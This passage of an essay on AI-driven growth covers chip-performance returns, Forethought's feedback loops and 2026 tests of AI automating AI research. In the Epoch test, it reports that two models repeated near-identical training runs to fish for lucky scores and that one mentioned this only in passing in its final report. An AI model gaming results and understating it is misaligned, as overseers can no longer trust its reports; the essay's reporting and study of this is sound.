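The estimate of r assumes that companies kept the same number of computers and replaced them with better ones. If they also bought more each year, computing grew faster than chip performance, and progress took more effort than the formula assumes. If spending on computers rose as fast as research spending in general, β/λ becomes 0.19 + a, and r falls below 1 when computing's share, a, is more than 81 percent. If the share was 50 percent, r is still 1.4.

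For chip design, this correction may be in the opposite direction. Intel's capacity for design work grew 35-fold from 2010 to 2024, or about 25 percent a year on the same continuous measure, which is less than the 35 percent the formula assumes. The problem is more serious in AI research. Shulman cited estimates that budgets for training large models had been doubling about every six months, so much of the progress there may have come from buying more chips.

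Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software, hardware production and energy would soon hold them back, and the task would again be to improve the whole economy. He also writes that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy.

The growth equation does not account for this because it allows more of one input to make up for a shortage of another. Suppose physical experiments make up 20 percent of chip research, and AI multiplies everything else by a million. Total research effort in the equation then rises by a factor of 1,000,000^0.8, or about 63,000. But if nothing can replace the experiments, Amdahl's law limits the increase to fivefold.

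Real research is probably somewhere between these extremes. The data on Moore's law cannot show where, because researchers, computers and laboratories all grew together. Nobody has seen what the chip industry would do with a million times as much thinking and the same number of test wafers.

Chip companies also benefited from outside research. Bloom and colleagues give the example of a discovery in another branch of materials science that leads to a better chip. Such help does not weaken their finding that research became less productive, since it would have made research look more productive than it was. But it means that r may be too high for a future in which AI speeds up only the chip companies' own research.

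Physical limits would end the process in any case. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that present chip technology could improve about 100-fold. A complete redesign could bring the total gain to about a million-fold, at which point chips would use close to the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. A million-fold gain is 20 doublings, slightly fewer than the industry achieved between 1971 and 2014.

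The limit matters more when manufacturing sets a minimum time for each round. In the example with r at 4.3, if no doubling can take less than six months, the doubling time stops shrinking at the fourth doubling. Chips reach the 100-fold limit in about 5.7 years, instead of 13 years at the old pace. That would be a very large change for the chip industry, but the acceleration would last less than four years.

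Thorstad gives another reason not to extend a growth curve too far. World population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, because families began to have fewer children. Similarly, the growth model fits 43 years of research done by people, and applying it to an industry run by AI assumes that nothing else about the process changes.

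### Chess ratings and chip performance

Another objection is that computers will keep improving, but that this will not make them much better at design. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, made this argument in 2018 on the blog of CITP, the university's technology policy centre, using chess as an example. For more than 30 years, the computing power available to chess programs and the efficiency of their algorithms both grew exponentially, but the programs' ratings on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in almost a straight line.

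Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. The rate at which a machine's intelligence I increases would then depend on the logarithm of I:

dI/dt = log I

If design speed were proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, a machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 would design only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 1,000. Over time T, intelligence would grow roughly as T × log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten found such diminishing returns very plausible but wrote that nobody could know for sure.

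Thorstad extends the argument to Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil-reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing have brought at best linear gains. He also notes that the number of transistors on a leading chip rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, though few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, however. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and 800 points means 100 to one. If a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. We are less free to choose the scale for chips, because the chip's performance passes into the next round, and that did grow exponentially.

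Felten's equation could still apply to how well a single AI program designs. But Shulman points out that twice as many computers can also run twice as many copies of a program, which can work on different problems. The copies would get in each other's way, as people do, but the model's λ already accounts for that. A lower λ makes growth accelerate more slowly but does not move the threshold as long as r stays the same.

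Felten and Thorstad have a stronger case against self-improvement in AI software. There, the AI's skill at research carries over into the next round, and nobody has a way to measure that skill comparable to counting transistors.

### Forethought's three loops

Forethought separates AI software from chips because the two have different delays. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done by people at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.

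The table gives Forethought's rough estimates for each loop by itself. The last column shows how much the loop could increase effective computing, meaning the computing available after allowing for better software.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Doublings of output when input doubles | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | About 3 months to train a new model | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 50 percent | Trillion-fold |
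| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 5, fewer for thinking alone | 65 percent | Million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | At least 1 | 80 percent | 100,000-fold on Earth |

The software loop is the fastest but has the least certain returns. The chip loops could be stronger, but each round takes longer. The production loop has the best chance of accelerating because doubling the number of robots doubles the number of new robots and factories they can build, if raw materials do not run short.

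Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for the first two loops together and 90 percent for all three. These judgements assume that AI already does all the relevant work, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war, so Forethought's overall odds are lower.

The estimate of about five doublings for chip technology agrees with the simple calculation from Moore's law. Forethought expects the true figure to be lower when AI supplies only the thinking, but still above one. The fitted model agrees if r is 4.3 and thinking makes up half of the research effort, since doubling the thinking alone then brings 2.15 doublings of performance. If r is 1.7, with the same share of thinking, it brings only 0.85, and the chip loop would accelerate only if one of the other loops contributed.

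Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what could happen if AI improves only its own software while the number of chips stays fixed. It estimates that the computing large language models need to reach a given level of performance has been halving about every six months. Two obstacles could still prevent an explosion. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments AI researchers can run at once, and training each new model takes months.

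Forethought replies that better algorithms also make experiments and training more efficient. If efficiency doubles, a three-month training run for the same model takes six weeks. However, AI companies have usually used such gains to train more capable models, and a company that does this still waits three months. To shorten the rounds, it has to give up some of the improvement in each one.

Forethought considers several outcomes plausible. In one, AI software rapidly improves about a thousand-fold and then slows down, followed by slower growth through chips and factories. In another, the first two loops are too weak to accelerate, so progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as robots build more factories. Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is strongest against the factory loop, because mining, building factories and supplying energy all take time, and a delay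 in any one can hold back the rest.

### How much AI research can AI do?

All these calculations begin with AI that can take over much of the research. AI companies report that AI already does a large part of the daily work. Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. By May 2026, its Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

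By mid-August 2026, AI agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes them as research interns that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Someone had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced.

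Research speeds up much less than coding does, because writing code is only part of the work (Amdahl's law). OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects the supply of computing power to limit progress more as other obstacles disappear.

AI has also begun to train other AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, from a fairly vague instruction. Training another model is closer to a closed loop than writing code for human researchers, but Luna is smaller than Sol, so Sol was not building its own successor.

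In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI can invent new training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Without internet access, the models had to find a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen this method.

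Owen and Bye estimate that Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and even that seemed to come from copying earlier methods. On a generous reading the figure was 35 percent, but that was before correcting for two problems. Sol's method made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeating nearly identical runs until one did well by chance. Fable 5 made no real improvement. It also repeated runs, which it described while working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing.

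Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training but still did not match its results. Neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the original paper. Having the right idea was not enough, because the models also had trouble making it work. The misleading reports also mean that a person has to check each result before anyone can build on it.

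This was a single task, and a different invention might have suited the models better. But other tests had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

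AI does better when a computer can score every attempt. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. They started from a version that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5, another Claude model, did far better than the rest, but every successful change resembled something researchers had already published. AlphaEvolve's improvements to kernels also came from a task with a fast and reliable score.

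The models are improving quickly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI some of the research group's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would a colleague's work. The best models scored 65 percent on average. In an earlier trial by one of the group's researchers, AI had failed every task, and he had not expected that to change until the end of the decade.

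None of these tests involved chip research, which Forethought expects AI to take over later than AI research. Experienced chip engineers pass on much of their knowledge to new ones without writing it down, so AI companies have little of it to train on. Feedback is also slower in chip research. The agents in Epoch's test could try many ideas within one project by running them on graphics processors, but an agent with an idea for a better transistor may have to wait three months for a wafer to test it on.
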